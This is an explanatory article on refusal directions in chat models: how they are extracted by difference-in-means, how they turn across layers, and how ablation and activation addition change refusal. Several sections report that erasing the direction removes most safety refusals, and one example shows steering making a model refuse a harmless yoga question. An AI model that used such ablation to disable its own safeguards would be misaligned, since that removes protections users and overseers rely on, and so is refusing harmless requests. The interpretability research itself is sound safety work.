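# How refusal directions change across the layers of a language model

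## Refusal directions and how they are measured

Chat models are language models that developers have trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. They answer most requests and refuse some, usually the ones that look harmful. A refusal often opens with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The numbers a model computes while producing a reply also differ consistently between refused and answered requests. These numbers form vectors, so the difference between them has a direction. A *refusal direction* is a direction along which refused and answered prompts differ, and along which changing the model's internal state affects refusal.

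Researchers can compute a refusal direction from each of a model's dozens of layers, but many studies use only one of these directions. Whether it can substitute for the others depends on how information passes from layer to layer.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through the layers (32 of them in Llama-3 8B, 80 in Qwen 72B). Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector of a later token can pick up what came earlier in the text. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on:

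$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of token $i$ as it enters layer $l$. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

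Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running vector the *residual stream*. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and every output so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can store different things in different parts of the space. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. The update rule above leaves out normalisation, which rescales the input to each part. Researchers still routinely make this simplification, for example in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

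Such a vector, recorded on a particular prompt, is usually called an activation. The activation "at layer 12" is the vector that layer 12 receives, so it doesn't include layer 12's own output. If layers are numbered from 0, it is the sum of 25 contributions: the embedding, twelve attention outputs and twelve MLP outputs. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) likewise counts $2l+1$ upstream components for layer $l$. A refusal direction from layer 12 therefore reflects the combined contributions of the embedding and layers 0 to 11.

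Before a chat model receives a request, software places it in a fixed chat template: a marker that opens the user's turn, the request, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker for the start of the model's reply. The *post-instruction tokens* are the template tokens after the request. Llama-3 has five: an end-of-turn marker, three tokens that form a header for the assistant, and a double line break.

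These tokens are good places to measure because they are the same for every prompt. If the vectors at the double line break differ between two prompts, the difference must have come from earlier tokens through attention. The template tokens are also the last ones the model processes before it starts generating its response. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that the safety decisions of many chat models rely heavily on information gathered in this template region.

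### Difference-in-means and cosine similarity

The standard way to get a refusal direction is simple. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averages the activations of each set at a fixed layer and token, and subtracts:

$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$$

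This is the *difference-in-means*, a vector whose length is the distance between the two averages and whose direction points from one to the other. Researchers who want only the direction divide the vector by its length to get the unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. At a given token position, the formula gives one *per-layer direction* for each layer. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, so it yields 160 candidates.

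The method has hardly changed since 2024, though details vary. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used 32 prompts per set. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applied the method to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, averaging over all the end-of-prompt template tokens or over the whole reasoning trace instead of using a single token.

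Difference-in-means captures any average difference between the two sets of prompts, whether or not it relates to refusal. In these experiments, harmful prompts ask for things like phishing schemes and harmless ones ask for things like the benefits of going to college, so the sets also differ in subject matter. A more serious problem is that the prompts are grouped by whether they are harmful, not by whether the model refuses them. A well-behaved chat model refuses nearly all harmful prompts and very few harmless ones, so subtracting the means can't by itself separate harmfulness from refusal.

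To compare two directions, researchers use *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, not their lengths. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and −1 opposite directions. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3 8B's residual stream, typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.3 therefore indicates a real relation, even though the angle is about 73 degrees.

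The cosine between one activation from a prompt and a refusal direction indicates how strongly the prompt expresses that direction. The cosine between the refusal directions of two layers, called *cross-layer cosine similarity*, is the basic measure of how far the direction has turned between them.

### Two interventions

A direction that separates two sets of prompts might play no part in producing refusals, so researchers test its effect by changing the activations and observing the output.

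*Directional ablation* removes from an activation its component along the direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

If $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ pointed along the first axis, removing the component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ would set the first coordinate to zero and leave the others unchanged. If the model then stops refusing harmful requests, its refusals of those requests depended on that component.

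*Activation addition* goes the other way and adds the whole difference-in-means vector to the activations on a harmless prompt:

$$\mathbf{x}^{(l)\prime} = \mathbf{x}^{(l)} + \mathbf{r}^{(l)}$$

Adding the difference vector to the average harmless activation gives exactly the average harmful activation, so at the layer and token where the vector was measured, the addition moves a typical harmless prompt's activation to where a typical harmful prompt's would be. Some later studies, including one by Joad and colleagues, instead add a unit vector multiplied by an adjustable strength. If the model then refuses a harmless request, the added vector was enough to cause the refusal.

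*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 treatment of deep learning theory, describes ablation (removing a direction) as evidence of necessity only on the prompts tested, and steering (adding a direction) as evidence of sufficiency only in a given context. On other prompts, a different feature might compensate for the missing one. An added vector might also produce a refusal by a route the model never takes by itself. Either operation can also push activations into regions the model does not normally visit, where its behaviour reveals little about how it ordinarily works.

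That last risk varies by intervention. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared ablation with subtracting the difference vector, and measured how well the altered model still predicted its own ordinary answers to harmless prompts. For Llama-3 8B, the prediction loss (lower is better) was 0.195 with no intervention, 0.213 under ablation and 0.441 under subtraction. Ablation is therefore much cleaner for measurement. Activations on harmless prompts contain little of the refusal direction, so ablation barely changes them, while subtraction always shifts them by the vector's full length.

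### The single-direction result

Nearly all later work on refusal directions starts from the study by Arditi and colleagues. They examined 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-in-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless training prompts, at every layer and every post-instruction token. They then kept the one vector per model that performed best on separate validation prompts.

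They tested it on 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and 100 harmless ones. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests. Ablating the direction reduced refusals across the models; Llama-3 8B went from refusing 95% of harmful requests to refusing 1%. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information, since yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

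Benchmark scores suggest that ablation stops refusals without breaking the model. With the direction erased, Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9 before. Scores on most other tests also changed little, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, dropped in all 13 models. Some of its questions deal with conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that chat models refuse to discuss.

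Counting refusals is imprecise. The team searched each reply for stock phrases, but a reply can contain none of them and still not do what the user asked. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, the altered Llama-3 70B offered to help but then explained that the Earth is round. The phrase search counted this as a non-refusal, so the team also had a second model, Llama Guard 2, judge whether each reply was safe. On Llama-3 8B, ablation cut the share of safe replies from 97% to 15%, a large drop but smaller than the refusal count alone would suggest.

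Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as their worked example and argue for a narrower conclusion. On their account, intervening on the direction shows that changing the activations changes refusal, on average, under the conditions tested. It does not show that the direction is the only mechanism of refusal, since other mechanisms might have the same effect. It also does not show that the model represents refusal as a concept, because a vector that controls a behaviour may mix several concepts together. This narrower reading seems right, and it is consistent with both the experimental result and later findings.

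Arditi and colleagues (2024) describe their work as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how best to extract the refusal direction, and they warn that the finding may not carry over to untested models, especially larger ones. They also say that the direction's meaning is unclear. The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, but the vector could equally represent something like "harm" or "danger".

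One of their own experiments supports that worry. They took the direction from four chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base models, which have had no instruction or safety training and do not refuse harmful requests by default. The base models' activations also aligned with the direction on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, so something other than a decision to refuse must account for the alignment. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) later identified a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Joad and colleagues call the single-direction account incomplete, and other researchers have replaced it with a space of several dimensions.

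### One layer in, all layers out

The three steps of the 2024 experiment cover different parts of the network. The experiment extracts the direction from one layer, the *extraction layer*. In the addition step, it adds the direction only at that layer, but at every token position. In the ablation step, it removes the direction at every layer and token position, once when the residual stream enters a layer and again after attention has added its output. In Llama-3 8B, for example, it measures the direction at layer 12 and removes it at all 32 layers.

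There is a good reason to ablate everywhere. A single ablation deletes only what earlier components have written, and later layers can write the same component back. Addition needs no such repetition, because the residual stream carries the added vector forward by itself. (*Component and Dimension Sparsity* ablates at one location only, the input of the extraction layer, because its aim is to trace which upstream components build the direction.)

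But the arrangement takes for granted that layer 12's direction means something at layer 3 and at layer 30. The update rule gives no assurance of that. Averages add up just as vectors do, so at a fixed token the per-layer directions obey a rule of the same form:

$$\mathbf{r}^{(l+1)} = \mathbf{r}^{(l)} + \Delta\text{Attn}^{(l)} + \Delta\text{MLP}^{(l)}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average output of that part on harmful prompts minus its average output on harmless ones. Neighbouring layers should have similar directions as long as these additions are small beside the total. Over twenty layers, though, small additions can turn the vector a long way.

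Suppose the direction at layer 30 has a cosine of 0.5 with the one from layer 12. Removing layer 12's direction from it leaves $\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2}$ of its length, or about 87%. If ablating layer 12's direction at every layer still stops refusals, layer 30's direction may matter little, or ablation at earlier layers may have prevented the difference at layer 30 from forming. The supposition could also be wrong, and the direction may hardly change between the two layers. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it gives the same result in each case.

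Researchers still need to find out how the refusal direction changes with depth, at which layer and token to measure it, and how much they can conclude about other layers from a measurement at one layer.

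## How the refusal direction turns from layer to layer

The refusal direction *turns*, or rotates, between two layers if their per-layer directions point different ways. The size of the turn is the angle between them, so a cross-layer cosine similarity of 0.5 means a turn of 60 degrees. The rest of the residual stream need not rotate too, because a layer can turn the refusal direction by adding a vector while leaving other directions unchanged.

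Angles between refusal directions at different layers are meaningful because every layer adds its output to the same running vector, the residual stream. The stream's axes are arbitrary. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that rotating the stream the same way at every layer, and changing the weights to match, gives a model that computes the same function. This rotation also preserves every cosine between layers, so the measured turning doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

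### What makes the direction turn

Write $\mathbf{d}^{(l)}$ for everything that layer $l$ adds to the difference vector, attention and MLP together, so that

$$\mathbf{r}^{(l+1)} = \mathbf{r}^{(l)} + \mathbf{d}^{(l)}$$

Now split $\mathbf{d}^{(l)}$ into a part along $\mathbf{r}^{(l)}$, of length $a$ (negative if it points backwards), and a part at right angles to it, of length $b$. As long as the backward part doesn't cancel the whole vector, the angle $\theta$ between the old and new directions satisfies

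$$\tan\theta = \frac{b}{\|\mathbf{r}^{(l)}\| + a}$$

If $b$ is zero, the angle is zero, and the layer has just changed the vector's length. Only the part of the layer's output perpendicular to the direction can turn it.

If a three-dimensional residual stream has a difference vector of (10, 0, 0) and the next layer adds (2, 5, 0), the new difference vector is (12, 5, 0). The 2 only lengthens the vector, while the 5 also turns it. The new vector has length 13, and its cosine with the old one is 12/13, or 0.92, an angle of about 23 degrees. A further layer adds (0, 0, 13), which is at right angles to all the earlier vectors. The resulting vector, (12, 5, 13), has a cosine of 0.71 with the previous vector and 0.65 with the first.

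The two turns in this example are 23 and 45 degrees, but the first and last vectors are only 49 degrees apart because the turns happen in different planes. Adding up the turns between neighbouring layers doesn't give the total turn, so researchers have to compare every pair of layers. The first coordinate grows from 10 to 12 and stays there. The cosine with the first vector still falls to 0.65, because later layers add large components in other directions.

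A vector can grow without turning, but its length affects how far each layer turns it. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a vector of length 2.5 by about 22 degrees, and a vector of length 10 by less than 6. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that the refusal difference vector grows steadily from a length of 2.5 at layer 8 to 7.7 at layer 24. A perpendicular addition of fixed size would therefore turn it only about a third as far at layer 24 as at layer 8. But later layers often make larger additions, so the direction doesn't necessarily settle as the vector grows.

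### Chance and measurement noise

Cosines between random directions in $d$ dimensions average zero and have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, for 4,096 dimensions. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports measurements consistent with this. It compared a random vector with the refusal direction and two persona-related directions at layer 20 of a Llama and a Qwen model, and every cosine was below 0.05 in absolute value.

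It is easy to exceed this level, though, and a cosine of 0.3 between two layers may have nothing to do with refusal, because activations vary much more along some dimensions than others. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that layer 4 of the language model Pythia 12B introduces two outlier dimensions with very high variance, which then dominate comparisons between layers. If harmful and harmless prompts differ along dimensions like these, the difference vectors of many layers will look alike for that reason alone.

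Noise has the opposite effect and makes directions look as if they have turned more than they have. Each per-layer direction is an estimate from a finite set of prompts. Suppose two estimates of the same vector $\mathbf{r}$ each contain an independent error of length $n$, at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$ and to each other. Their cosine is then

$$c = \frac{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2 + n^2}$$

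and each estimate has a cosine of $\sqrt{c}$ with the true direction. A layer with a short difference vector and large errors will look poorly aligned with every other layer, even if its true direction is the same as theirs. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a study of how directions for various concepts form, therefore split each set of prompts in half, computed the direction separately from each half at one layer, and used the agreement between the halves as the baseline for judging rotation.

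Estimates of the refusal direction are good in late layers and sometimes poor in earlier ones. *RAS* (2026) built refusal directions for a Llama model from five prompt sets and found an average cosine of 0.94 between them over layers 22 to 30. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, repeatedly resampled their prompts and got cosines above 0.9 in most cases, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early-to-middle layers of their trained Qwen3-8B models.

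A smaller model, Qwen-1.8B-Chat, shows the same weak spot. The project notes *Refusal as a Single Direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat* compare directions computed one prompt at a time with directions computed in batches, where software pads shorter prompts to a common length. The cosine between the two versions is 0.98 at layer 1, falls to 0.77 at layer 7 and 0.69 at layer 8, then rises to 0.93 at layer 11 and about 0.99 from layer 15 on. By the formula above, a cosine of 0.69 would limit the measured cosine between the layer 8 direction and a perfectly known direction to about 0.83. This limit is rough because the two versions use the same prompts, so their errors aren't independent. Still, some of the apparent turning around layer 8 must come from measurement error.

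### Maps of similarity between layers

Researchers usually show the similarities between layers as a heatmap, a square grid with one row and one column per layer. The colour of each cell gives the cosine between the refusal directions at two layers. The diagonal is always 1. If the direction settles at some depth, the later layers form a square block of high cosines. If it keeps turning, the cosines are high only near the diagonal and fall as the layers get further apart.

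*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) includes an early comparison of vectors across layers, though these vectors control a preference for immediate rewards, not refusal. In the 7B and 13B chat models, the vectors became less similar as the layers got further apart, but similarity fell more slowly in the second half of the network. The paper's explanation is that the representation "converges" once the model has extracted the abstract concept.

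Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, report a similar pattern for refusal in Qwen2.5-7B. They computed a candidate direction at two points in every layer, before attention and before the MLP, and averaged each candidate's cosine with all the others. The averages were high in the layers where refusal was strong. They say refusal emerges gradually with depth, stabilises, and then spikes again near the final layer, and they suspect the spike reflects a filtering step just before the model produces a token. This average hides some of the structure because a layer in the middle of a long block can have a high average just by having many similar neighbours. Vu and Nguyen also measured activations after normalisation, which rescales each coordinate by a factor specific to that point in the network, so their cosines don't purely reflect how the direction turns in the residual stream.

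A forum study compared seven small chat models by the same method. It used 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, written by a DeepSeek model to be as close as possible except in intent. One pair consists of a question about how to smuggle prohibited items through airport security and a question about how airport security can detect them. This pairing reduces the differences in subject matter that usually contaminate a difference-in-means. The author took activations at the final token, computed one direction per layer and mapped how similar the directions were between layers.

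The author then ablated one layer's direction at a time from the stream while the model answered harmful prompts (100 in most runs). A DeepSeek model scored each reply 0, 0.5 or 1 for compliance, and separately for coherence. A layer's compliance score is the average over prompts, so 21% could mean 21 full answers in 100, or 42 partial ones.

In Qwen-1.8B-Chat, which has 24 layers, the early directions differ from one another, and the direction changes little from about layer 14 onward. The directions that controlled refusal best also came from layers 14 to 16, with layer 15's giving the highest compliance, 91%. For full ablation with layer 14's direction, compliance was 89.4% with matched harmless prompts and 89.6% with unrelated ones, so the difference in subject matter seems to have little to do with the direction's effect, at least in this model.

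Llama-3.1-8B also has a large block of similar directions, from about layer 15 of 32 onwards, but its most effective directions come from earlier layers. The notes on this model, *Refusal Structure Across Models*, give compliance scores of 10% for layer 8, 80% for layer 9, 34% for layer 10, 57% for layer 11 and 30% for layer 12. The differences between neighbouring layers are much too large to come from the choice of 100 prompts, which would typically shift a score by at most five points. The layer 12 score is also hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' result for the older Llama-3 8B, where ablating a direction from layer 12 stopped nearly all refusals. The two studies used different model versions, prompts and ways of choosing the token, any of which could explain the discrepancy.

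In Llama-3.2-1B, similarity is high only between nearby layers and fades quickly with distance, so the map has no late block. Ablation is also much less effective. According to *Refusal Representation in LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct*, layer 9 of 16 gave the best result, 21%, followed by layer 8 with 15% and layer 10 with 14%. The per-layer directions still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, so poor separation doesn't explain the weak effect. The gap between the two groups is about 6.0 standard deviations at layer 9 and keeps growing to 6.8 at layer 15, while the direction's effect on refusal declines.

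The author ran the same test on four more models and judged for each whether a single direction was enough to suppress most refusals.

| Model | Highest compliance with one direction | Is one direction enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | about 96% | Yes |
| Qwen-1.8B-Chat | about 90% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | about 90% | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 80% | Yes |
| Phi-3-mini | about 39% | Partly |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 21% | No |
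| Llama-3.2-3B | about 15% | No |

Size can't be the whole explanation, because the two Qwen models are smaller than Llama-3.2-3B. The author proposes that some models compress refusal into one direction while others spread it over several. To test this, the author ablated the directions from layers 7 to 10 of Llama-3.2-1B together, and compliance rose from 21% to about 36%. This fits the idea that each of these layers holds something the others miss, but compliance was still well short of 100%. Replies to milder requests changed more than replies about murder or explosives, so the remaining refusals may depend on something that none of the four directions captures.

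The study is useful but limited. One person ran it, using models from a single family to write the synthetic prompts and to act as judge. All seven models tested have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Scores can also change considerably between runs. When the author repeated the test on 500 more varied prompts, the best single-layer score for Llama-3.2-3B rose from 15% to 26%, and combining three layers of Llama-3.2-1B worked better than combining five. Small differences therefore seem unreliable, though the large gap between 90% and 20% seems likely to hold. The link between settled directions and strong control rests on few cases, since the author describes detailed maps for only three models.

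### Whether refusal is decided early

The paper interprets the Llama-3.1-8B results as showing that the decision to refuse forms around layer 9 and that later layers carry it forward with slight refinements, which would explain why their directions are so similar. This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks.

The ablation removes layer 9's direction from the residual stream at every depth, so its success means that refusals depend on that direction somewhere in the network, possibly long after layer 9. It doesn't show where the model decides to refuse. Ablating the late directions has only a weak effect, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the later layers carry the decision along the direction they share. If they did, ablating that direction everywhere should stop the refusals. The decision may instead travel in a component that the late difference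 vectors mostly miss, in which case those vectors might mostly contain a by-product of recognising harmful requests.

One would also expect high similarity if the later layers did very little and earlier contributions stayed in the residual stream. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes this persistence from several layers building a feature together. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) found similarities above 95% between the whole activations of adjacent late layers, and took this as a sign that such layers add little new information. A difference vector leaves out whatever the two groups of prompts have in common, so it may be less stable than the whole activation. But a component from an earlier layer can persist in it in the same way, whether or not the model still uses it.

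If the difference between harmful and harmless prompts merely persisted, with later layers adding nothing to it, the difference vector would keep a constant length. In *Persona Non Grata*, its length triples between layers 8 and 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, so later layers must be adding to it. Where the vector grows but hardly turns, most of the addition must lie along the existing direction. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and neither gives both the length and the cosine for the same pair of layers. Still, it suggests that layers in this model's late block reinforce the existing direction as well as carry it forward.

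It is less clear what gets reinforced. It could be the decision to refuse, or a judgement that the request is harmful, which later studies separate from refusal. Separating groups of prompts at an early layer also doesn't show that the model's reply is settled by then. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026), for example, presented the same scenes in three prompt forms, which were already separable at layer 1. The study tested the link with refusal using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher along a direction than a randomly chosen answered one. The AUC first exceeded 0.95 at layer 31 and reached 0.996 or more in layers 50 to 55.

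Nguyen and colleagues tested timing more directly with activation patching. They ran a harmful prompt, replaced the activation at one layer with the corresponding activation from a harmless prompt, and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between a refusing and a complying first token. Patching late layers had the largest effects in all three models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was lowest at layer 12 and rose from there under two of the three training methods.

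Patching is biased toward late layers, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict an early decision. Near the output, the replaced activation holds almost all the information the model has left for choosing its next token, so replacing it tends to have a large effect wherever the decision took place. In Gemma-2-9B trained with written reasoning, adding a refusal vector at layers 22 to 26, where the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was largest relative to the stream, reduced successful attacks by 18.8 percentage points. Adding it at the layers with the largest patching effects reduced successful attacks by only 5.8 points. Most of those layers were later, where an added vector has fewer layers left to act on.

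The evidence best supports the conclusion that, by about layer 9, Llama-3.1-8B has formed a direction that its refusals depend on. It is still unclear whether the decision to refuse is also complete by then.

### The size of the difference after different kinds of training

The length of a difference vector is hard to interpret by itself, because activations as a whole tend to get longer with depth. Each part of a layer also normalises its input before using it, so a difference of length 5 matters more in a stream of length 20 than in one of length 200. Nguyen and colleagues therefore divide the difference vector at each layer by the average length of the activations there:

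$$m^{(l)} = \frac{\|\mathbf{r}^{(l)}\|}{\mu^{(l)}}, \qquad \mu^{(l)} = \frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{\text{harmful}} \|\mathbf{x}^{(l)}\| + \sum_{\text{harmless}} \|\mathbf{x}^{(l)}\|\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts in each group. The division changes the length and leaves the direction alone. If a difference merely persisted in a growing stream, $m$ would fall with depth. When $m$ rises, the layers are adding to the difference faster than the stream as a whole is growing.

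They used this measure to compare three ways of teaching refusal to the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The second preceded each answer with a written explanation of why the request is safe or harmful. The third, ORPO, trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

In Llama-3.1-8B, both plain fine-tuning and ORPO made the normalised difference peak at layers 22 to 27 of 32 and then decline. In Qwen3-8B, the peak was at layers 22 to 30 of 36. When these two models were trained with explanations, the difference rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. In Gemma-2-9B, ORPO made the difference grow very large in the late layers, rather than peak earlier and fall as in the other two models.

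The rise up to layer 22 or later is further evidence against simple persistence, at least in these models. The decline that follows may occur because later layers cancel part of the difference, or because the difference stays the same while the rest of the residual stream grows.

The training method also changes where the direction points. At each layer, Nguyen and colleagues compared the refusal directions that plain fine-tuning, ORPO and training with explanations produced in the same base model. In all three models, the fine-tuning and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with explanations. The similarity also varied with depth. In Gemma-2-9B, all three directions partly converged in layers 13 to 21, after which the cosine similarity between the fine-tuning and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72. In Qwen3-8B, only those two converged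 in the middle layers. Convergence was weakest in Llama-3.1-8B.

So a map of how the refusal direction turns in one chat model reflects that model's training as well as its architecture. But the training method may not explain all of the differences. ORPO needs rejected answers as well as preferred ones, so its training set contained 11,179 prompts, compared with 20,000 for the other methods. The team also fixed the random seed, so it is unclear how much the directions would vary between two training runs of the same kind.

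### Other features turn too

Directions for other features also turn from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues encountered this while trying to read a model's provisional next-token prediction from its intermediate layers. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final decoding step directly to an earlier activation. It works reasonably well on GPT-2 but gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in the example they show from GPT-Neo-2.7B. One reason is that different layers can represent the same feature differently, which they call representational drift.

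Their solution, the tuned lens, learns a separate translation for each layer, made up of a matrix $A_\ell$ that changes the basis and a constant vector $\mathbf{b}_\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell\mathbf{h}_\ell + \mathbf{b}_\ell)$$

A translation learned at one layer usually works at nearby layers with only a small loss of accuracy. Across pairs of layers in Pythia 12B, the loss was larger where the patterns of variation in the activations were less alike (a rank correlation of −0.78). This resembles the refusal map of Llama-3.2-1B, where only nearby layers have similar refusal directions. The comparison is limited because the tuned lens translates everything relevant to the next token, and a single direction could stay fixed while most others change.

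In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of features from many layers. It identifies each feature by the inputs that activate it and gives it a separate vector at each layer, so the same feature can have different directions at different layers. Most features had much more stable directions than expected by chance, but the directions still drifted substantially, even across layers where the features remained strong. Some features kept a fairly constant direction, while others turned rapidly throughout the network.

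Lindsey and colleagues concluded that these features are "not simply passively relayed via residual connections". They also compared features shared by an MLP's input and output, and found their directions only weakly related. MLPs appear to pass on many features largely unmodified, but in a different direction. If refusal behaves like this, a later layer could carry the same information as an earlier one in a direction that has low cosine similarity with the earlier direction. A dark cell in a heatmap then wouldn't mean that something new had replaced the refusal signal.

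These results were preliminary, and *fmxcoders* has since cast doubt on how well standard crosscoders identify features that span layers. Such a feature has sizeable vectors at many layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively drive its activation. So some of the drift might come from the crosscoder grouping vectors that don't belong to one feature in the model. A difference-in-means avoids this problem because the researcher chooses the two groups of prompts in advance.

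*Geometric Evolution Maps* used differences of means to study 17 concepts across 29 models, comparing each concept's direction at the start and end of the layers where the concept forms. The directions typically turned a long way over those layers and settled once the concept had formed. Refusal in Qwen-1.8B-Chat and Llama-3.1-8B follows this pattern. Llama-3.2-1B fits less well because its refusal direction keeps turning through the layers where the two groups of prompts are furthest apart.

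If most features turn, refusal may turn with them. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* describes how Bhattacharya and Kolli split the change from one layer to the next into the rigid rotation that best matches the two sets of activations and a remainder that no rotation can explain. A rigid rotation preserves the angles between features, so two directions could each turn 80 degrees over ten layers and still have the same cosine with each other at every layer.

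*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found roughly this in models with 28 to 34 layers. Its directions for risk-related behaviour turned so much with depth that those from distant layers were often nearly perpendicular. The most stable one, for a risk-taking persona, kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 over 14 to 16 layers. The relations between directions at the same layer were much more stable. Comparing two directions layer by layer cancels their common rotation, whereas averaging each one over all layers first mixes nearly perpendicular vectors and destroys the relation. Any comparison between refusal and another feature, such as harmfulness, should therefore also use directions from the same layer.

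## Where the signals for harmfulness and refusal merge and separate

A chat model can answer a request even when its activations resemble those on harmful requests, or when it labels the request harmful if asked. This often happens with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A model can also refuse a request that is harmless by either of these measures.

If judging and refusing can come apart, each may have its own direction. A *harmfulness direction* tracks the model's judgement that a request is harmful, whatever the model then does about it. The usual difference-in-means can't separate this direction from refusal. Write $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{HR}$ for the average activation on harmful requests that the model refuses, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{HA}$ for harmful requests that it answers, and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{BA}$ for harmless (benign) requests that it answers.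 At any one layer and token,

$$\underbrace{\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{HR}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{BA}}_{\text{difference-in-means}} \;=\; \underbrace{(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{HR}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{HA})}_{\text{refusal part}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{HA}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{BA})}_{\text{harmfulness part}}$$

The split doesn't fully separate harmfulness from refusal, since the harmful requests a model answers may be milder than the ones it refuses. But it shows that the standard vector mixes the two signals, in proportions that can change with layer and token.

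The directions measured at two tokens can merge or separate across layers even when the angle between the underlying harmfulness and refusal parts stays the same. Suppose the harmfulness part always points along the first axis and the refusal part along the second. At the last token of the request, the difference vector is (13, 0) in both a middle and a late layer, so it contains only harmfulness. At a later template token, it is (12, 5) in the middle layer and (5, 12) in the late one. The cosine between the vectors at the two tokens then falls from 0.92 to 0.38 because the template token's vector contains less harmfulness and more refusal.

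### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

Zhao and colleagues started from the observation that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request (the post-instruction tokens) are missing. The last token of the request and the last template token can both attend to the whole request, so something that matters for refusal seems to happen between those two positions.

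To test whether activations cluster by harmfulness or by the model's behaviour, the researchers sorted requests without jailbreak wording by harmfulness and by the model's response. Refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones served as reference clusters. The other two groups, answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones, were the informative cases. The answered harmful requests should lie near the refused harmful ones if activations cluster by harmfulness, and near the answered harmless ones if they cluster by behaviour.

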